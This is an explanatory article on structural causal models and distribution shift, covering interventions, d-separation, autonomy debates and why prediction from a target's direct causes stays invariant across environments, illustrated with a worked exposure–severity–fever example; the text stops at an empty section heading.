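# Structural causal models and distribution shift: why some learned relationships hold in new environments and others break

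## What is a structural causal model, and what is distribution shift?

Machine-learning systems predict using relationships learned from training data, and some of those relationships change when a system is used in a new environment. Researchers call this change in the data "distribution shift". A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes. It offers one account of which relationships hold after a shift and which break.

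*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a hypothetical neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow pictures come from green pastures and most of its camel pictures from deserts. Training reduces the number of mistakes, and the network can do this by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Suppose the two animals are equally common, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The landscape rule is then right 90% of the time without using any pixels of the animal. On a sandy beach, the same rule labels every cow a camel.

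*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. The tagger labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". The paper also tests a classifier on images from camera traps, which are motion-triggered wildlife cameras that stay in one place. The classifier was trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on new images from those locations and 41% on images from nine locations absent from training, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, so scenery probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

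Newer models still rely on context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 of them and found that removing an object's natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Shown only the background, six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time. *Stranger Things* (2026) reports gaps of 5 to 11 points linked to whether objects appear with the things that usually accompany them.

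Such numbers are easy to overinterpret. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) traced the errors of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, to regions of the image, and attributed only 7 to 9% of the errors to the background. Yet when they used an image-editing model to move objects from 33 classes onto 20 kinds of background, accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with large differences between classes. The editing model may have caused some of that drop. The two results are compatible because ordinary photographs rarely separate an animal from its habitat, so a dependence on habitat causes few errors until the animal appears somewhere else.

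### Risk, training and shift

Write $Y$ for the target, the variable to predict, and $X$ for the features, the variables that serve to predict it. Training data come from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$ and deployment data from $P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$. Distribution shift means that

$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y).$$

The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss. With squared error as the loss, its risk under a distribution $P$ is

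$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

Nobody can compute this in practice, because nobody knows $P$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is what ordinary training amounts to, replaces the expectation with an average over the $m$ training examples and picks the function with the lowest average from some class $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)^2.$$

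If the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that ERM works when the class of functions is suitably restricted and the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The average training loss then approaches the true risk as data accumulate.

But it is the risk under the training distribution. The risk at deployment is

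$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) = R_{\text{train}}(f) + \big[R_{\text{deploy}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f)\big],$$

and more training data from the same source say nothing about the bracket. Two classifiers can agree on every picture of a pasture or a desert and disagree on every picture of a beach. No amount of pasture will settle which of them is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, asks when low training risk implies low risk on a new distribution and replies that the answer is never "always": some relation has to hold between the environments in the data and the one at deployment. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, had already called the problem unsolvable without assumptions. The argument is over which assumptions.

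The usual terms classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not, from concept shift, where $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. Label shift is a change in how common each value of the target is. These terms are useful, but they describe how the distribution changed, not why. When the cow classifier is used at the beach, the same change of setting can be either concept shift or covariate shift, depending on the classifier's features. If its only feature is the colour of the landscape, the probability of "cow" given "beige" has changed, which is concept shift. If the features also include the animal's shape, and shape determines the label, then $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed and this is covariate shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework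 for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that the label "out-of-distribution" does not by itself determine which local mechanism changed.

### The equations

An SCM supplies a list of mechanisms that could change. In the standard definition, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give in nearly this form, an SCM over variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ has one structural equation per variable,

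$$X_i := f_i\big(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i),\, N_i\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

together with a distribution for the noise terms $N_1, \dots, N_n$. The set $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ holds the causal parents of $X_i$, also known as its direct causes: the other variables that appear in its equation. The function $f_i$ is deterministic, so all randomness enters through the noise, which stands for whatever the model leaves unmeasured. The equation for $X_i$ and the distribution of $N_i$ together make up the mechanism of $X_i$.

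The definition usually comes with two conditions. The first is that the noise terms are independent of one another. This excludes hidden common causes, because an unmeasured variable that affected two of the $X_i$ would enter both of their noise terms and make them dependent. The second condition is about the causal graph, which has a node for every variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. This graph must be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

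The symbol $:=$ denotes assignment, as in a computer program, so the right side determines the left. The assignment $X_2 := Y + N_2$ implies that $Y = X_2 - N_2$, but $Y$ is not generated from $X_2$ and $N_2$.

A model with three variables is enough for most of the theory of shift. It is the first example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, with every noise variance set to 1:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2,$$

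where $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Its graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. One might think of $X_1$ as a patient's exposure to a virus, $Y$ as the severity of the infection and $X_2$ as the fever that follows. The target is $Y$. One feature is a cause of it and the other an effect.

We generate data from the model by drawing the noise and then computing the equations in causal order, parents before children. For example, if the draws are $N_1 = 0.5$, $N_Y = -1.2$ and $N_2 = 0.3$, then one data point is $X_1 = 0.5$, $Y = 0.5 - 1.2 = -0.7$ and $X_2 = -0.7 + 0.3 = -0.4$. Because the graph has no cycles, a suitable order always exists, and repeating the procedure gives a sample from a single well-defined joint distribution. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise defines an SCM as a sequence of assignments that builds a joint distribution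 from independent noise.

That joint distribution has a special form. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution is a product in which each variable appears conditional on all the variables before it. Put the variables in causal order. Once the parents of $X_i$ have fixed values, the only thing left to vary in its equation is $N_i$, and $N_i$ is independent of everything computed earlier. The other earlier variables therefore drop out of the condition, and

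$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)\big).$$

Each factor belongs to one mechanism. For the three-variable model, the factorization is $p(x_1)\,p(y \mid x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid y)$, where the factors are normal distributions with variance 1 and means $0$, $x_1$ and $y$. The joint distribution also equals $p(x_2)\,p(y \mid x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid y)$. Changing the equation for $X_1$ changes only $p(x_1)$ in the causal factorization, but generally changes all three factors in the other.

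### Predicting a variable and changing it

A variable is a child of each of its parents. Its ancestors are all the variables from which a chain of forward-pointing arrows leads to it, and it is a descendant of each of them. In the running model, $X_1$ is the parent of $Y$ and an ancestor of $X_2$, while $X_2$ is a child of $Y$ and a descendant of both $X_1$ and $Y$.

As a predictor, the child does better than the parent here. The variances of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ are 1, 2 and 3, and the correlation with $Y$ comes to 0.71 for $X_1$ and 0.82 for $X_2$. With unlimited data and linear functions, ERM settles on

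$$\hat Y = \tfrac{1}{2} X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} X_2.$$

This predictor's error is $(N_Y - N_2)/2$, so its risk is $\tfrac12$, compared with 1 for the best predictor that uses only $X_1$. Ordinary training gives the effect as much weight as the cause, which is optimal for data from this distribution. Whether those weights remain optimal at deployment depends on which equations have changed.

$X_2$ predicts $Y$, but changing $X_2$ does not change $Y$. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define causal effects in terms of interventions, which set a variable from outside. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to different values can change the distribution of the second. If we observe that $X_2 = 3$, the expected value of $Y$ is 2. If we instead set $X_2$ to 3, overriding its equation, the expected value of $Y$ remains 0, because $X_2$ does not appear in the equations that determine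 $Y$. Setting $X_1$ to 3 changes the expected value of $Y$ to 3. In the medical example, a high temperature is good evidence of a severe infection, but warming the patient does not make the infection worse.

Data from one setting cannot reveal this difference unaided. Consider a second SCM with every arrow turned round:

$$X_2 := M_2, \qquad Y := \tfrac{2}{3} X_2 + M_Y, \qquad X_1 := \tfrac{1}{2} Y + M_1,$$

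with independent normal noises of mean 0 and variances $3$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac12$. A short calculation gives the same variances and covariances as before, and for normal variables with mean zero that makes the joint distribution identical. No sample, however large, tells the two models apart. Yet in the second one, forcing $X_2$ to 3 raises the expected value of $Y$ to 2. An SCM therefore contains more than a probability distribution, and the surplus is exactly what one needs in order to reason about settings where some of the equations have changed. It has to come from somewhere: background knowledge, experiments, further assumptions, or data from more than one environment.

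### Reading independence off the graph

A causal graph does imply conditional independences in data from a single setting. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them adds no information about the other. All the conditional independences that a graph implies follow from three small patterns within it.

In a chain $A \to B \to C$, $A$ and $C$ are dependent, but conditioning on $B$ makes them independent. The running model is the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation 0.58. Once $Y$ is known, the only remaining uncertainty about $X_2$ comes from $N_2$, which is independent of $X_1$.

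A fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, behaves the same way, but here the reason is that $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$. Countries that eat more chocolate per head win more Nobel prizes per head. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest that economic factors drive both. If national wealth were the only link, the correlation would vanish among countries of equal wealth.

In a collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, by contrast, the two causes start out independent, and conditioning on their common effect makes them dependent. Suppose two independent illnesses each affect 10% of people, and a person coughs if and only if they have at least one of them. In the whole population, having one illness doesn't change the chance of having the other. Among people who cough, 19% of the population, the chance of having the first illness is $0.10/0.19$, or about 53%. If we learn that a coughing patient has the second illness,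 the chance of the first drops back to 10%, because the second illness is enough to explain the cough.

Larger graphs need a rule that combines these patterns, and the rule is d-separation (the "d" is for "directed"), which dates from the 1980s. Take two variables $A$ and $C$ and a set $S$ of other variables. A path between $A$ and $C$ is any route along the arrows, ignoring their direction. The set $S$ blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

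- some variable on the path that is not a collider there belongs to $S$;
- some collider on the path is outside $S$, and so are all of its descendants.

If $S$ blocks every path between $A$ and $C$, then $S$ d-separates them, and they are conditionally independent given $S$.

The clause about descendants often confuses people. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) works through a graph whose core can be described in terms of weather. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the garden sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Two paths join rain and sprinkler, one through the season and one through the wet pavement. Conditioning on the season blocks the first, and the collider at the pavement blocks the second, so rain and sprinkler are independent within a given season. Conditioning on slipperiness as well opens the second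 path, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider. Someone who has just slipped should therefore think rain more likely after hearing that the sprinkler was off.

As Geiger and colleagues state the theorem, if $S$ d-separates two variables, they are conditionally independent given $S$ in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If $S$ fails to d-separate them, they are dependent given $S$ in at least one such distribution. A particular distribution can still have extra independences by coincidence. For example, let $Z := X + N_Z$ and $Y := Z - X + N_Y$. $X$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $Z$, but the two effects cancel exactly, leaving $Y = N_Z + N_Y$, which is independent of $X$. Doubling the coefficient on $Z$ makes $X$ and $Y$ dependent. In contrast, the independences that follow from d-separation hold for any choice of equations and noise distributions with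 the same arrows, as long as the noises stay independent.

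## How does an intervention turn one causal model into many environments?

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms of an SCM and leaves the others as they were. The altered equations form a new SCM with its own joint distribution, and that distribution is an environment. In the notation of Arjovsky and colleagues, an intervention $e$ swaps some of the structural equations for new ones,

$$X_i^e := f_i^e\big(\mathrm{Pa}^e(X_i^e),\, N_i^e\big),$$

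where the function, the parents and the noise may all differ from the originals. The variables whose mechanisms differ between two environments make up the shift set $D$. Comparing the new environment with the original one, we get

$$p^e(x) = \prod_{i \in D} p^e\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}^e(x_i)\big) \prod_{i \notin D} p\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)\big).$$

Only the factors in the left-hand product are new.

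The definition of an intervention doesn't require an experimenter. Switching to a different hospital or a worse thermometer also counts. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) focuses mainly on environments that nobody designed, where the analyst doesn't know which variables the intervention affected.

### Five ways to change an equation

The running model has exposure $X_1$, severity $Y$ and fever $X_2$. Ordinary training gives the predictor $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$, which has risk 0.5, while predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has risk 1. The table shows each predictor's risk when we replace the fever equation after training.

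| What changes | New equation for fever | Possible cause | Risk of $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ | Risk of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $X_2 := Y + N_2$ | | 0.5 | 1 |
| value fixed | $X_2 := 3$ | stuck thermometer | 3.5 | 1 |
| function | $X_2 := \tfrac12 Y + N_2$ | fever-reducing drug | 0.875 | 1 |
| noise | $X_2 := Y + 3N_2$ | imprecise thermometer | 2.5 | 1 |
| added shift | $X_2 := Y + N_2 + 2$ | thermometer reads high | 1.5 | 1 |
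| parents | $X_2 := X_1 + N_2$ | fever follows exposure directly | 1.25 | 1 |

In the row for the added shift, the trained predictor's error before the change was $(N_Y - N_2)/2$. Adding 2 to the fever adds 1 to every prediction, so the risk goes from $0.5$ to $0.5 + 1^2$. The last column is the same in every row because the fever equation plays no part in generating $X_1$ or $Y$; the next section proves this in general. In the row for the drug, the trained predictor's weights are no longer optimal, but it still has lower risk than the predictor that ignores fever.

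Changing exposure instead, say to $X_1 := 2N_1$, does no harm to either predictor. $N_1$ doesn't appear in their errors.

Papers use different terms for these interventions. Peters and colleagues call fixing a variable's value a do-intervention, and include changes to the noise among "soft" interventions. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, call fixing a value a "hard" or "atomic" intervention, and use "soft" only for changing the coefficients while leaving the noise unchanged. An intervention can also affect many variables at once, and Peters and colleagues give the example of experiments that disable one gene and accidentally disturb others.

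Datasets can also differ because of selection, without any intervention. Suppose we split the patients of a single hospital by whether their fever is above average. At average exposure, $X_1 = 0$, the expected severity is 0.56 in the feverish group and $-0.56$ in the other. The relationship between exposure and severity differs between the groups because we selected on fever, an effect of the target, severity, even though every patient's data came from the same equations. Peters and colleagues show that splitting by a variable that is not a descendant of the target leaves the distribution of the target given its parents unchanged. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) similarly distinguishes "intrinsic" shifts, which occur in the mechanisms themselves, from the shifts that analysts observe after selection and with some variables unmeasured.

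### Which interventions to permit

If an intervention may change any part of the model, no predictor is guaranteed to work in the new environment. For example, replacing the severity equation with $Y := -X_1 + N_Y$ raises the risk of predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ from 1 to 5. Guarantees therefore cover only a stated class of permitted interventions, which the literature defines in two main ways.

Peters and colleagues let the features have any distribution whatever, but hold fixed the target's equation and the distribution of its noise. In their linear version,

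$$Y^e = \mu + \gamma^\top X^e + \varepsilon^e,$$

with the same $\mu$ and $\gamma$ in every environment. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the features with nonzero coefficients. If the data come from a linear SCM and no intervention acts on $Y$, the causal parents of $Y$ can be those features.

Arjovsky and colleagues require less to stay fixed. They permit an intervention if the graph stays acyclic, the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$ doesn't change, and the conditional variance of $Y^e$ given its parents stays within a finite range. They let the variance change because noise levels vary in real problems, and under squared error this doesn't affect the best prediction from the parents.

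The definition by Peters and colleagues excludes raising the variance of $N_Y$ from 1 to 4, whereas the one by Arjovsky and colleagues allows it as long as 4 is within the permitted range. After this change, the best prediction from exposure is still $X_1$, since the conditional mean minimises squared error, but its risk rises from 1 to 4. Without a bound on the variance, every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk, so worst-case risk could not rank them. Arjovsky and colleagues note that one can drop the bound by subtracting a baseline from the risk in each environment.

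The looser definition depends on the choice of loss. Suppose we replace $N_Y$ with an exponential variable minus 1, which is lopsided but also has mean 0 and variance 1. This satisfies all three of Arjovsky and colleagues' conditions. But under absolute error the best prediction is the conditional median, which drops from $X_1$ to about $X_1 - 0.31$. For a yes-or-no target such as "cow", the two definitions agree, because the mean of a variable that is 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the conditional mean determines the whole conditional distribution.

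Both definitions place few limits on how an intervention can change the features. Arjovsky and colleagues mention environments in which someone has switched off the Sun, and they explicitly allow $X_2 := 10^6$, which gives the trained predictor in the running model a risk of about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$.

### Covariate, label and concept shift as changed mechanisms

The type of a shift depends on the features in use as well as on what changed, as with the cow on the beach. Label shift has its usual strict sense here, meaning that $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. The next table gives the type of shift that generally results when one mechanism of the running model changes.

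| Changed mechanism | Predicting from $X_1$ | Predicting from $X_2$ | Predicting from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| exposure, $X_1$ | covariate shift | label shift | covariate shift |
| severity, $Y$ | concept shift | label shift | concept shift |
| fever, $X_2$ | no shift | concept shift | concept shift |

The intervention in the top row, $X_1 := 2N_1$, leaves $p(y \mid x_1, x_2)$ unchanged for someone who predicts from both features. For someone who predicts from fever alone, it causes label shift, because the variance of severity rises from 2 to 5 while fever still depends on severity in the same way. The best coefficient on fever rises from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac56$. Since $p(y \mid x_2)$ has changed, this is also concept shift under the broad definition in the previous section, so the categories overlap.

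"Concept shift" is the least informative of the three terms because it covers both a change in how exposure causes severity and a faulty thermometer. Leaving fever out of the predictor solves the problem if the thermometer is faulty, but leaving out features generally doesn't help if the severity mechanism has changed. A later section describes what does help in that case.

### Why "intervention" is not enough

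Without a restriction on which mechanisms change, calling a shift an intervention explains nothing. A short result by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, makes this plain. Their paper is about planning for an agent, such as a delivery rover, that cannot observe its whole situation. It defines a "stochastic shift intervention" on a variable $X$ with possible values $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The original mechanism produces a value, and the intervention then replaces $x_i$ with $x_j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, so that

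$$P(X = x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}(X); \sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^m p_{ij}\, P(X = x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(X)), \qquad \sum_j p_{ij} = 1.$$

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for any two conditional distributions of $X$ given its parents, some intervention of this kind turns one into the other. They set $p_{ij} = P'(X = x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}(X))$ for every $i$, where $P'$ is the target distribution, so the replacement ignores the original value and draws a new one from $P'$. This requires a separate table of probabilities for each combination of parent values, because a single table would leave two identical conditionals identical. For example, if 80% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people fall severely ill, we can swap the percentages by discarding each person's outcome and redrawing it, with a 10% chance of severe illness for the exposed and 80% for the unexposed.

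The intervention can't be identified from data before and after the shift, either. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that lands heads three times in four after a shift. The intervention could have left heads unchanged and turned half of the tails into heads, or it could have turned all tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

Any joint distribution of the three variables in the running model equals $p(x_1)\,p(y \mid x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1, y)$, so an intervention that replaces all three mechanisms, with $X_1$ as an extra parent of $X_2$, can produce any joint distribution. Any two distributions over the same variables can therefore arise from interventions on one SCM, and no data could contradict the claim that they did. But the claim that only the fever mechanism changed implies that exposure and severity have the same joint distribution in both environments,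 which data can refute.

### Autonomy

The central assumption of an SCM is that replacing one mechanism leaves the others intact. Economists call this autonomy, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls it modularity. Peters and colleagues trace it to *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, which the economist Trygve Haavelmo published in 1944. In Haavelmo's example, tests of a car on a flat, dry road might give an accurate relationship between pressure on the throttle and top speed, but that relationship would fail on a different road or after a change to the engine. The laws governing the engine's parts would hold under many more such changes, so they are more autonomous.

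Economists disagreed about what should stay fixed. At a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the 1960s, recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that the link between past and future might be the value of a parameter rather than the expected value of $y$ given $x$. One reply in the same volume was that the equation $y = \beta x$ could hardly give anything other than that expected value. The running model shows how Haavelmo could be right. When exposure becomes more variable, the coefficient on $Y$ in the fever equation stays at 1, yet the expected severity at a given fever changes. The parameter and the conditional expectation agree only if $x$ contains the right variables. Another contribution credits the economist Ragnar Frisch with the original idea of autonomy, a feature that stays the same when other things change. It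 contrasts this with Tjalling Koopmans's view that an equation is autonomous if one can move it from one model to another. Koopmans's version is close to the modern one, in which an intervention replaces one equation and keeps the rest.

### Do shifts touch only a few mechanisms?

Autonomy means that mechanisms can change separately, but it doesn't imply that they usually do. Researchers add that assumption through the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) defines it as the hypothesis that distribution shifts result from changes in only a subset of the mechanisms.

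*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of a child who chooses the starting position $X$ of a ball on a track, where a light barrier measures the ball's speed $Y$. An older child tends to choose higher positions, which changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y \mid X)$. Moving the light barrier does the reverse. To change $P(Y)$ but not $P(X \mid Y)$, one would have to alter both the child's behaviour and the measuring equipment in ways that happened to match.

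If the hypothesis is true, the causal factorization is the one in which few factors change. Doubling the exposure noise in the running model changes only $p(x_1)$ in the causal factorization, but it changes all three factors in the reversed one: the variance of fever rises from 3 to 6, the coefficient of severity on fever from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac56$, and the coefficient of exposure on severity from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac45$. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal models, since only part of the model needs to adapt after a shift.

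*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* assumes that each mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability below one half, and that mechanisms shift independently. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) encodes the hypothesis that few mechanisms change as a Bayesian prior that favours small shift probabilities. These assumptions still allow many changes in a large model. If each mechanism changes independently with probability 0.1, a model with three variables has no changes 73% of the time, but a model with a hundred has ten on average. For prediction, which mechanisms change matters more than how many. A predictor that would fail after a single change to the target's mechanism may still work after ten changes to the features' mechanisms.

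### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that mechanisms can always change separately. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) describes a toaster in which a lever moves the rack that holds the bread. The rack is bolted to the lever, so while the toaster is intact, no separate cause can move the rack alone. One could remove the bolts, but Cartwright regards them as part of what makes the device this toaster, not as another cause inside it. She adds that if all causal systems had to be modular, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse. Under that requirement, if a sealed casing prevented anyone from altering one step without altering them all, the steps inside would not count as causing one another.

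Cartwright mainly argues against a stronger condition than the one an SCM needs. The stronger condition requires every effect to have a cause of its own that can set it to any value without changing the laws. Pearl's modularity requires only that another system be possible in which one law is different and the rest are the same. Cartwright sees no grounds for assuming that such a system always exists, but says this is not the topic of her paper.

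The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that effects with the same obvious causes still differ in their background conditions, which can provide a way to change each effect separately. Cartwright replies that a disturbance usually breaks the link between cause and effect instead of adjusting the effect, and that conditions such as the bolts don't vary independently because they all come from one design.

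Hausman and Woodward give a more general defence in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999). The causal Markov condition, which justified the causal factorization, requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. They argue that this condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate effects, and that nobody can give up one without the other. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they responded to criticism from Cartwright by acknowledging gaps in the argument and rebuilding it. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that the proof is invalid and that its premise concerns a particular test for causation rather than the power to manipulate.

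Predicting under shift doesn't require settling this debate. A rule that predicts the rack's movement from the lever's will work in every toaster with intact bolts, however much the heating elements differ, and will fail when the bolts are missing. The rule is reliable as long as the shifts that actually occur don't alter the link between lever and rack. Cartwright's objection does apply to anyone who assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. A new drug might fight the infection and also lower the patient's temperature directly, changing the severity and fever mechanisms together. An SCM can represent this, but neither definition of a permitted intervention covers it if the drug alters the expected severity at a given exposure.

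### Many small random shifts

A rival statistical model drops the idea that anything stays exactly fixed. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, have in mind cases such as replication studies, where teams follow the same protocol and many small unintended differences affect every part of the data. They start from the deployment distribution $P^0$, divide its probability into $m$ equal pieces, multiply each piece by an independent positive random weight $W$ and rescale the total to 1. The result is a training distribution. For any function $\phi$ of the data with finite variance, and with enough samples, the average $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\phi]$ in the training data satisfies approximately

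$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}^0[\phi] \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathbb{E}[W]^2}\,\mathrm{Var}^0(\phi)\right).$$

The relationship between features and target shifts along with everything else. For a subgroup defined by its features, the typical shift in the mean of $Y$ is proportional to the standard deviation of $Y$ in the subgroup and inversely proportional to the square root of the subgroup's share of the population. The mean of $Y$ in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population therefore typically shifts ten times as much as the mean in the whole population, if $Y$ is equally variable in both. Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that there may be no invariant representation under such shifts.

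Part of Jeong and Rothenhäusler's evidence is gene-expression data from 450 donors and 44 tissues. They compared the standardized covariances of 1,000 random gene pairs across tissues. For some pairs of tissues, the covariances in one predicted those in the other well. The $R^2$ was 0.71 for one pair of tissues and 0.02 for another. Correlated random shifts would produce such patterns, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler know of no earlier model of shift that implies them. But this isn't strong evidence against sparse mechanism shifts, because a single changed mechanism can also cause widespread changes in covariances. In the running model, a change to exposure alone alters every variance and covariance.

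In their other test, they trained a model to predict income from US census data. They started with data from California, added growing amounts from Puerto Rico and tested the model on other states. For Texas, the error first fell and then rose, both with equal weights and with weights designed for covariate shift. When they gave each source one overall weight, chosen to match the mix of occupations in Texas, the error stayed low. This supports their way of weighting sources, but they didn't compare it with a predictor that used only the causes of income.

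Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, use an intermediate model in which the features can change arbitrarily and dense random shocks alter the relationship between features and outcome. They recommend combining predictions of the long-term outcome with predictions of a short-term proxy for it, and find this approach robust to the strength of the shift.

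The choice between these pictures affects which predictor is preferable. Suppose that every relationship in the running model drifts a little, so that $Y := 1.1X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 := 0.9Y + N_2$. Neither definition of a permitted intervention allows this drift, because it changes the severity equation. Yet the trained predictor's risk rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, while predicting from exposure alone has risk 1.01. With a stuck thermometer, the trained predictor had risk 3.5 and predicting from exposure alone had risk 1.

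## Why does prediction from direct causes hold when other predictions break?

Predicting severity from exposure had a risk of 1 under every change to the fever equation in the previous section. This is one case of a general result, the first proposition in the paper by Peters and colleagues. Suppose that every environment comes from interventions on one SCM, that none of them changes the target's mechanism, and that in each environment the target's noise is independent of the noise of the target's ancestors. Then any two environments $e$ and $e'$ satisfy

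$$P^{e}\big(Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) = x\big) = P^{e'}\big(Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) = x\big)$$

for every $x$ at which both sides exist. The causal parents are therefore an invariant feature set, meaning a set of features given which the target has the same conditional distribution in every environment considered.

The proof takes only a few lines. In environment $e$, the target's equation is

$$Y^e = f_Y\big(\mathrm{Pa}(Y)^e, N_Y^e\big).$$

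The function $f_Y$ has no superscript because no intervention changes it, and $N_Y^e$ has the same distribution in every environment for the same reason. Because the graph is acyclic, we can compute the parents before $Y$, using only the noise of $Y$'s ancestors. That noise is independent of $N_Y^e$, so the parents are independent of it too. Learning that the parents equal $x$ therefore tells us nothing about $N_Y^e$, and

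$$P^e\big(Y \le y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) = x\big) = P\big(f_Y(x, N_Y) \le y\big).$$

No term on the right-hand side depends on $e$. In the running model, severity given exposure $x$ is normally distributed with mean $x$ and variance 1, however the equations for exposure and fever change.

### What the premises do

The last line of the proof does not depend on $e$ because the target mechanism stays the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only the conditional mean to stay the same, which is enough when the loss is squared error.

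Because the noise is independent, we can drop the condition on the parents. This independence fails if a hidden common cause affects both exposure and severity, which a later section covers. Still, the assumption is weaker than the one in the standard definition of an SCM, where all the noise terms are independent of one another. An unmeasured variable that raises both severity and fever does not invalidate a prediction from exposure, because fever is not an ancestor of severity. Peters and colleagues also allow some feedback among the features, but no cycle that includes the target.

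The result also requires the features to include all of the target's parents. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, point out that if one parent is not measured, a prediction from the others averages over the unmeasured parent's likely values. Those values can change between environments even when the target's mechanism does not.

The proof doesn't assume linearity or normal distributions. It holds however many features change and however much they change, and we don't need to know which ones changed. Interventions can even rearrange the arrows among the other variables. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) describes this as covariate shift that holds for a subset of the features, meaning that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same when $x$ contains only the parents, though it may change when $x$ contains all the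 features.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom presents differently in populations with different skin tones, so a model trained on all four features in one population can predict poorly in another. The disease still depends on its two causes in the same way in both populations.

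Training data cannot show whether the target's mechanism will stay the same at deployment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress this, whereas Peters and colleagues think the assumption that it stays the same can often be verified. The main application in Peters and colleagues is to experiments that delete single genes in yeast, where the researchers know whether they deleted the target gene. The two positions are compatible because this assurance comes from the design of the experiment, not from the measurements. Someone moving a diagnostic model to a new hospital usually has no such assurance.

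### The running model, calculated

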